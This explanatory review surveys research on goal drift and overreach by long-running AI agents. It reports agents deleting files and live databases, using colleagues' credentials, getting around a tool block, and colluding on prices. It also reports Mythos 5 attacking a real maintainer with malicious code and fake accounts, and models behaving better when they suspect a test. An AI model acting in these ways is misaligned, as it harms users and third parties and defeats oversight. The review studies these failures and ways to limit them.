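The Tileworld agents could revise their plans, but the program fixed their goal. A language model's goal is text in its context window, alongside every email, tool result and note it reads. A message can therefore change what the model pursues as well as take up its time.

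### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this kind of goal drift in a stock-trading simulation. They told a model to manage an invented fund with one goal, either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model read news and emails that favored the other goal but contained no direct instruction to switch.

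The researchers sorted the stocks into those that served the assigned goal and those that served the competing one, then compared each run with a baseline run without pressure. If an agent put 80% of its available money into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

When the instructions only stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with profit as the goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 with low emissions as the goal. Drift nearly disappeared when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal". Some of the drift under the simpler instructions may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a vague mandate, since a human manager might also give some weight to complaints from the fund's own stakeholders. Messages caused the most drift when they appealed to the model's tendency to be helpful, for example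 by suggesting that higher profits would benefit pension funds, and blunt demands caused less.

In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily, as a means to its real goal of low emissions, and switch back once the fund reached a certain size. This resembles a situation people worry about, in which an agent comes to treat a subgoal as its main goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, and with pressure added it kept almost perfectly to its goal for over 100,000 tokens. In general, agents failed to sell the old stocks more often than they bought new ones of the wrong kind. An accounts agent that drifted in this way would be hard to catch, because it would leave last month's arrangements in place.

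Arike and colleagues tested three explanations:

- **Distance from the instructions.** They replaced the temporary phase with one repeated token of the same total length. Most drift scores fell sharply, so distance alone explains little.
- **Pattern-matching.** They replaced the agent's earlier replies and tool calls with random strings. The more of these the agent saw, the more it drifted, which suggests that models tend to continue whatever their earlier turns have been doing.
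- **Reasoning about the goal.** They had models continue each other's runs. GPT-4o mini drifted less after Claude's history, while Claude began to buy the wrong stocks after GPT-4o mini's.

They attribute the drift mainly to pattern-matching, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The random strings are also an imperfect test, because a model that copies the strings can't trade at all and so gets the highest possible drift score even though it hasn't adopted another goal.

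### Taking over another agent's history

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o-mini and seven newer models, counting versions with and without reasoning as separate models. They scored each quarter on its own, so an agent could recover from a poor score in an earlier quarter. If an agent had invested all its money, its score was the share of that money in the wrong stocks.

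All seven newer models, when given the strongly worded profit goal, showed no drift beyond minor fluctuations over 30 quarters of pressure. Each model then took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 quarters, and continued it for ten more. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. When the models instead took over a GPT-4o-mini run with a temporary goal lasting 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old holdings.

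Another experiment tested for the opposite mistake, sticking to an old goal after the instructions change. The researchers let a model do its own trading for 15 quarters, then rewrote its instructions to give it the other goal.

| Model | After taking over the drifting run | After its instructions changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Returned to the assigned goal | Adopted the new goal |
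| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | Usually knew the goal but struggled to pursue it | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Usually knew the goal but struggled to pursue it | Mostly adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Continued the drift | Adopted the new goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift | Kept the old goal |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning also kept the old goal. Qwen3-235B appears to change goals too readily in one column and not readily enough in the other, but in both cases it continued the behavior already in the transcript, as the pattern-matching explanation predicts. The second test was somewhat unfair because the researchers edited the instructions at the top of the transcript without announcing the change, whereas a manager would normally send a new message.

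Inherited drift matters for an always-on agent because each run starts from what earlier runs left behind. If the wholesale firm installs a newer model mid-quarter, that model will read the old one's notes. If the old model had been waiving late fees for weeks, the new one might continue, even if it would never have started on its own. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, also warns that compressing a long history to fit the context can silently remove a constraint. A harness can reduce both risks by repeating the full mandate at the start of each run and storing limits separately from the agent's own notes.

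### Weeks in charge of a business

The trading simulation classifies every stock by the goal it serves. Broader mandates have no such classification, so it is harder to tell whether an agent has drifted from its goal or is doing poor work.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models order stock, set prices and pay daily fees for a simulated vending machine over more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or went off on tangents from which they rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to when the context window filled up, so a lack of memory probably doesn't explain them.

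The best models now keep going much more steadily. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, during which suppliers may overcharge it or go out of business. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. According to Andon Labs, the top models use their tools at a consistent rate all year and get good prices. The company calculated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times what Astra earned. The gap is probably due more to limited business skill than to losing track of the goal.

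Real customers can be harder to manage than simulated ones. In 2025 Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office under the name Claudius. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. When one pointed out that a staff discount made little sense if 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes, then brought them back within days. Claudius did not give up the aim of running a profitable shop by granting any single discount, but together the discounts contributed to the shop's losses. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as emerging gradually from steps that each look plausible. Planning at the start may not prevent this drift, and a check at the end may find it only after much work has been wasted.

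Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, in which weeks with a loss largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before answering a request. A second agent, Seymour Cash, which supervised Claudius as "CEO", was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and the number of refunds tripled. On some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same model, so Cash shared many of Claudius's weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of the problems, which fits the finding that appeals to helpfulness were the most effective pressure on the trading agents.

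In the AI Village, a project of the group AI Digest, agents with their own computers and a shared chat get a new open-ended goal every one to four weeks. Many of their derailments began with mistaken beliefs. When the agents chose their own goals in October 2025, they kept struggling with "platform bugs" that were mostly their own mistakes in using the screen, according to AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025). In a second week of self-chosen goals that December, they started with long write-ups of supposed bugs, until one of the project's creators reminded them that most were user error. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped when it was only clicking in the wrong place, according to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* Gemini 3 Pro, which had to empty an inbox, archived every email at once, which met the stated goal but not its purpose.

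A false belief can also persist after the run that produced it. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how other agents in the Village can pick up an invented claim, write it down and base decisions on it. At the wholesale firm, a single incorrect note that a customer has closed could lead several agents to stop chasing its debt.

An agent can also abandon its goal by doing nothing. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports on seven models that each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Almost all chose to sleep most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight.

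The newest test of this kind gives an odd result. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each ran five real businesses, and all 15 lost money over 77 hours, which is a short time for a new business. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the averages:

| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
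| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra won because it spent little. It also turned away paying customers because it read a 24-hour delivery rule too literally. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten all three, so we can't tell from the ranking whether an agent kept to its goal or gave up on it.

### Harmless distractions

Even irrelevant information can interfere with an agent's goal. *MINTEval* (2026) inserted one, three or five irrelevant sentences between the facts that agents had to remember. Performance generally fell as the number of inserted sentences rose. A system that searched its memory for relevant passages declined most when the extra sentences came from novels, because it often retrieved them instead of the facts.

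Irrelevant instructions cause a different problem, since an agent may carry them out. *No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) adapted 89 programming and system tasks by removing a necessary detail from the request and hiding it in a file or other material that the agent would naturally come across. The same material also contained a harmless, unrelated instruction, such as to create a marker file. To complete the task without doing unrelated work, the agent had to use the detail and ignore the instruction.

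The researchers multiplied two rates. The first is how often an agent solved the task after seeing the detail, counting only tasks it could solve with the full request. The second is how often it ignored the irrelevant instruction after seeing it.

| Model | Used the needed detail | Ignored the irrelevant instruction | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 72% | 52% | 37% |
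| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 12% | 9% |

GPT-5.5 was the best of the ten models at the original tasks but among the worst at ignoring irrelevant instructions. Most agents that followed the irrelevant instruction still finished the real task, so a manager who checked only the result would notice nothing wrong. For example, the accounts agent might correct all forty contact details but also start a log because of an instruction in an old file.

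Mavali and colleagues also tried six defenses against prompt injection. With these defenses, agents obeyed fewer irrelevant instructions but also missed details they needed. An agent that has to find its tasks in emails and meeting minutes would have the same trouble if it followed a general rule to distrust whatever it reads.

### Testing both kinds of error

A test of whether agents keep to their goal should also reward them for changing course when new information warrants it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists outdated assumptions among the reasons agents fail at long tasks. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which the user revises a request after the agent's actions have had lasting effects.

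Evaluators could test an agent with an open-ended mandate by sending it the same proposed change from different people. For example, a manager could tell an accounts agent to stop charging late fees, and in another version a customer could argue for this at length. A third version would contain only random server readings, like the irrelevant background noise in *SKILL.state* (2026). The score would be the share of the manager's changes that the agent adopts, multiplied by the share of the other messages after which it keeps its goal. An agent that never changed its goal would score zero, as would one that always did. Half of the runs should begin with a history in which an earlier agent has already drifted, because most of the newer models' weaknesses in the trading simulation did not appear when they started with a clean history.

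### When the goal is wrong

Menon and colleagues also tested resistance to drift in a hospital simulation. They told agents to put insured patients first in an emergency room queue, where critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Patient deaths and messages from the administration pressured the agents to treat the most severe cases first instead. Most of the newer models kept prioritizing by insurance status, which the test scored as success.

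An agent that holds firmly to a bad goal does more damage than one that drifts from its goal. Menon and colleagues point out that today's agents are less able to deceive or manipulate people over long periods because they can't pursue a goal steadily, and that more persistent agents might also resist correction. Even a goal that seems harmless can lead a persistent agent into bad conduct. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that three models running competing vending machines for a simulated year began coordinating prices. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

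Suppose a mandate runs for 13 weeks, and each week spent pursuing its goal gains the company 10 points if the goal is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. An agent that drifts into useless work after two weeks gains or loses 20 points, while one that persists gains or loses 130. The persistent agent does better on average only if the goal is more likely right than wrong. If the manager can notice a wrong goal and stop the agent after three weeks, the persistent agent loses at most 30 points and gains on average whenever the goal has more than a 19% chance of being right. This assumes that the agent gives up the old goal when someone replaces it, which Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to do.

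## Does more initiative lead to unauthorized action, and do limits hold?

An agent overreaches when it takes an action outside what the person authorized while doing a legitimate task. Researchers have only recently begun to count such cases. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists just one paper that measures them.

### A cleanup that goes too far

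In *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old settings file that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the two junk files and ask about the rest. Three of the four agent products tested also destroyed the old settings file, and in one run Claude Code deleted all five files.

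Qu and colleagues count an action as overreach if the request didn't authorize it, even by implication, and it either changes something or reads a file marked as sensitive. A plan the agent never carries out doesn't count.

Each scenario contains traps, such as the settings file. A scenario is useful only if a careful agent can avoid its traps and a reckless one sometimes triggers them. The researchers first tested each scenario with three scripted behaviors, one cautious, one moderate and one overeager. They kept it only if an agent could finish the task without triggering a trap, and if the overeager script triggered every trap that the cautious one did and at least one more. The moderate script had to fall between the other two or match one of them. This left 500 scenarios.

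Software then recorded what real agents did in these scenarios, and fixed rules determined whether they had triggered a trap. People rechecked 50 runs and found that 76% of those the rules had flagged were real overreach, and that the rules had missed no cases. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
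| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

The model columns give the share of runs with overreach. The researchers turned off permission checks, so the figures show what agents do without them. OpenHands, which they describe as a harness that asks before continuing, had the least overreach and the most completed tasks, although its results exclude runs that timed out.

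In a separate set of 76 scenarios, agents in Claude Code overreached in 0% to 4% of runs when the request stated what they were allowed to do, and in 16% to 21% when the researchers removed that passage. The effect was much smaller, at 2.6 points for one model, when the researchers also varied the scenarios in other ways. Qu and colleagues conclude that the passage lets agents match text instead of working out the limits for themselves. That is a problem for a benchmark, but it helps managers that agents mostly obey written limits.

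An open-ended mandate can't list every limit. OpenAI advised users of its earlier ChatGPT agent to avoid vague requests such as "Check my email and handle everything", which is roughly the kind of mandate always-on agents now receive.

### Whether the harness or the model matters more

In *SNARE*, a later, larger test by much the same team, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) defined 24 types of overreach, such as using a password meant for something else or weakening a safety check that blocks progress. They ran 20 combinations of harness and model 500 times each and found overreach in 19.5% of the 10,000 runs.

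| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GLM-5 | MiniMax M2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 20% | 5% | 17% | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Codex CLI | 11% | 6% | 26% | 23% | 14% | 16% |
| Gemini CLI | 11% | 5% | 18% | 15% | 7% | 11% |
| OpenHands | 43% | 23% | 25% | 57% | 33% | 36% |

The researchers calculate that the harness explains 56% of the variation between combinations of model and harness, and the model explains 21%. The remaining 23% comes from how particular models and harnesses work together. For example, GLM-5 overreached in 8% of runs in Claude Code and 57% in OpenHands.

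The harness's large share depends heavily on OpenHands. Without it, the harness averages range only from 11% to 16%, while the model averages range from 6% to 20%, so the choice of model would matter more. GPT-5.3-Codex also had the lowest rate in all four harnesses.

OpenHands had the lowest rates in the first benchmark and the highest in the second, partly because the two define overreach differently. SNARE flags a run if the agent adds or deletes any file without being asked, even if the user would have welcomed the change, so leaving behind a harmless file of notes may count as overreach. SNARE also puts agents under pressure, for instance with a mention of a demo in five minutes. One of its additions tells the agent to feel free to clean up anything else, which arguably authorizes some of the deletions that the rules count as overreach.

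The overall rate of 19.5% also overstates how often agents would overreach in ordinary work. After at least 15 runs of each type for a given combination of model and harness, the software concentrated the remaining runs on scenarios where that combination had overreached most often. Qu and colleagues say their figures show how often they could provoke overreach. A firm can use the results to decide what to test, but it would have to test its own combination of model and harness.

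### Continuing real sessions

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, started from real work. They took 100 programming sessions from public projects, cut each one off partway, and had a language model play the user for up to three more exchanges. They steered each session toward three situations:

- The user asks only questions, such as why a program is slow, and never requests a change.
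- The system rejects the agent's own login, and a colleague's valid login is in a nearby file.
- The agent has to edit a file that turns out to be locked.

Three models produced 900 continuations in total. Average overreach was between 1.4 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten cases received the lowest score. Each model misused the colleague's login in between 1% and 6% of cases.

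Each model did worst in a different situation. DeepSeek V4 Pro misused the colleague's login most often, GPT-5.6 Terra bypassed the file lock most often, and Kimi K3 treated questions as instructions about twice as often as the next model. When the project's instruction file explicitly prohibited bypassing the lock, the other two models stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi K3 still sometimes bypassed it.

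### Incidents outside the benchmarks

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent deleted a user's email. Qu and colleagues cite two larger losses, in which a Replit agent destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025 and a Cursor agent erased the live database of the company PocketOS and a backup stored in the same place in 2026. These cases show that overreach does real damage, but not how often it happens, because nobody has counted the comparable jobs that went well.

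The best-documented incident took place in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access and turned off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organizations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

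Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was an honest mistake by restarting the session from a summary of the earlier work, with simulated replies in place of the internet. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

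Yet when the researchers asked it directly, Mythos 5 often answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. About four additions were enough to make this the more common answer. The researchers think the model engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, in which its goal of completing the task shaped its conclusions about what was allowed. Its invalid arguments all supported the view that the maintainer was simulated.

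They then ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver a harmful program to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate was much lower for newer Claude models, at 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5. But it rose across OpenAI's models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

Neither trend is easy to interpret. The newer Claude models more often suspected that their alignment was being tested, which may be why they behaved well. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might have acted differently if it had thought they were real. The exercises were also unusual because they assigned agents to break into a system. An accounts agent would seldom have such a reason to attack anyone, though it might well use a colleague's password.

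### What each limit prevents

OpenAI's dots combine several limits. The simplest, reported by Southern, is that during unprompted research they can only read. This prevents a dot from deleting the settings file or sending a wrong credit note, but it can still read something it shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment on supervising agents, an agent reads a user's bank activity to help plan a travel budget, although the task never authorized this. A read-only agent could also reveal private information by including it in a web search. The restriction no longer helps once the agent starts work in which it may make changes.

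A second limit is to require approval for certain types of action, such as payments or deletions. This catches actions that are often harmful, but a single type can include both authorized and unauthorized actions. In the supervision experiment, people watched an agent take 18 actions in a simulated day. Eleven were necessary and 7 were overreach, and spending, sending and deleting each included some of both kinds. A person who approved all sending in advance would let the unwanted messages through, while one who had to approve each message would also have to review the necessary ones. Five of the 18 actions belonged to none of the types and ran automatically.

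Approval also fails if people stop reading what they approve. Suppose the accounts agent at the wholesale firm requests 100 approvals a week, two of them for things it shouldn't do. A manager who reads one request in five and approves the rest unread catches 0.4 bad actions a week on average. If the agent requested approval only for its 20 riskiest actions, the manager might read them all. Even if those 20 included only one of the two bad actions, the manager would catch more than twice as many as before. Requesting fewer approvals can therefore stop more bad actions, as long as the harness picks the requests well.

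The wording of a request matters too, because a manager will probably approve "delete five unused files" without learning that one of them contains the only copy of the passwords.

A separate check before the agent acts, which OpenAI also uses for dots, doesn't depend on a person's attention. The AISI results give some reason to think it can work, since Mythos 5 often judged an attack correctly when questioned directly but carried it out while working on the task. A fresh model that sees only the proposed action and the limits may judge better than one that has been working on the task for hours. But the check needs reliable facts, and Mythos 5 more often answered that the maintainer was simulated as the original task went on, so a check that relied on its notes would repeat the error. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a similar incident at Anthropic, in which the company's monitor would probably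 not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct because the model's faulty reasoning justified it.

Reversible steps limit the damage when other safeguards fail. If the cleanup agent had moved files to a trash folder, someone could have restored the passwords. But this works only if the agent can't also destroy the means of recovery, as the lost PocketOS backup shows. Reversible steps also can't undo a disclosure. In one SNARE scenario, agents in all four harnesses copied live database credentials into a file while converting data to a new format. If someone had read the file before it was deleted, the firm would still have to change the credentials.

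Logs let people find out what happened, but only afterward and only if they look. They are more useful if they show which agent acted. OpenAI gives the persistent agents it runs internally their own identity, and also uses isolated workspaces, automatic review and activity records. If an agent uses a colleague's login, the log is less useful because it attributes the agent's actions to the colleague.

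Limits work best when the agent has no way to change them. A file lock is weak if the agent's own account can remove it. According to Lim and Neo, Anthropic's report on Mythos 5 describes how the model got around a block on a programming tool by calling the tool under another name. For the failed payment job, an instruction to leave the IT team's system alone is useful, but an account without access to that system is safer. With that account, however, the agent can't make the repair even on a night when the IT team would have wanted it to.

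### Whether initiative and overreach go together

More initiative can lead to more unauthorized action simply because the agent acts more often. If an agent takes five unprompted actions a day and each has a 2% chance of being unauthorized, it will overreach on about 10% of days. If it takes 20 such actions a day, it will overreach on about 33% of days, even though its judgment is no worse. To stay at 10%, it would have to reduce its error rate to about 0.5% per action. A firm that gives its agent more freedom therefore needs better judgment from it just to keep the number of incidents the same.

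Some evidence suggests that training or instructions that make an agent more active also make each action more likely to be unauthorized. According to Lim and Neo, Moonshot reports that its Kimi K3 model is excessively proactive and suspects that training on long tasks is the cause. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exceeded the user's authorization in order to keep a task running. In one case it copied access credentials to another machine to restart a stalled job. In the safety argument about initiative, credentials are among the things that help with almost any goal.

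The same behavior can also count as a success in one test and a failure in another. Lim and Neo count it as overreach when a user asks why a program is slow and the agent speeds it up. A proactivity benchmark might reward this because the agent acted on a need the user hadn't asked it to address. Training a model on such benchmarks could easily make it do worse on tests for overreach.

Other results suggest that initiative and unauthorized action can be separated. Lim and Neo found that a different model did worst in each situation, whereas the same model should do worst in all of them if a general eagerness to act caused all overreach. Two of their three models stopped bypassing the lock when a written rule prohibited it. In the first coding benchmark, the harness with the least overreach also completed the most tasks. These results don't settle the question, because finishing assigned tasks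 is different from finding unassigned ones.

AutoBuddy-Bench requires agents to find their own work, but an agent that kept going could hardly overreach, because the researchers had authorized every change in advance. Proactivity tests, which reward agents for acting, use different tasks and mostly different models from overreach tests, which penalize agents for acting. A model that never did anything unprompted would score very well on an overreach test.

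Low rates of harm today may also reflect what models can't yet do. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The AISI exercises show the same problem on a smaller scale. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, their reasoning mainly cited a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore weak evidence of restraint. For Opus 5 and the later Claude models, the main stated reason was that the attack was harmful or out of scope.

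The evidence so far fits the view that more initiative creates more opportunities for overreach, and that careless training can also increase the error rate. Nothing in it suggests that a more active agent must have worse judgment about what it is allowed to do.

### Measuring both rates on the same tasks

To answer this question, researchers would have to measure initiative and overreach for the same models on the same tasks. The initiative rate would be the share of unassigned problems on which the agent takes a useful, authorized step. The overreach rate would be the share of runs in which it takes an unauthorized action.

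The same fault in the payment job could appear in two versions. In one, the accounts agent's mandate covers repairs to the job. In the other, the job belongs to the IT team, but an old message contains an administrator's password that would let the agent repair it. An agent that repairs the job in the first version and reports the fault in the second shows initiative without overreach. One that repairs the job in both shows initiative but ignores the limits of its authority, and one that does nothing in either shows neither initiative nor overreach.

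Researchers could then make the same model more active, through its instructions or further training, and see how the rates of initiative and overreach change. If initiative rises from 40% to 70% while overreach stays at 2% of runs, developers can increase initiative without increasing overreach. If overreach rises to 4%, they should check whether the agent took more actions or made more mistakes per action. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% with 80% probability would take roughly 1,200 runs at each level of activity, far more than the 100 sessions per situation in Lim and Neo's study. Researchers should also test each model in several harnesses, since a harness that requires approval before continuing could hide a model's tendency to overreach.

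The agents must not suspect that they are being tested. Continuing real sessions seems to help. Lim and Neo had a judge compare transcripts with real ones. It picked their continuations as the more realistic 42% of the time, the original sessions 43% of the time, and sessions that a model had invented from scratch 29% of the time. For office work, a firm would have to provide such sessions from its own records, with the agent's actions confined to a copy of the firm's systems.
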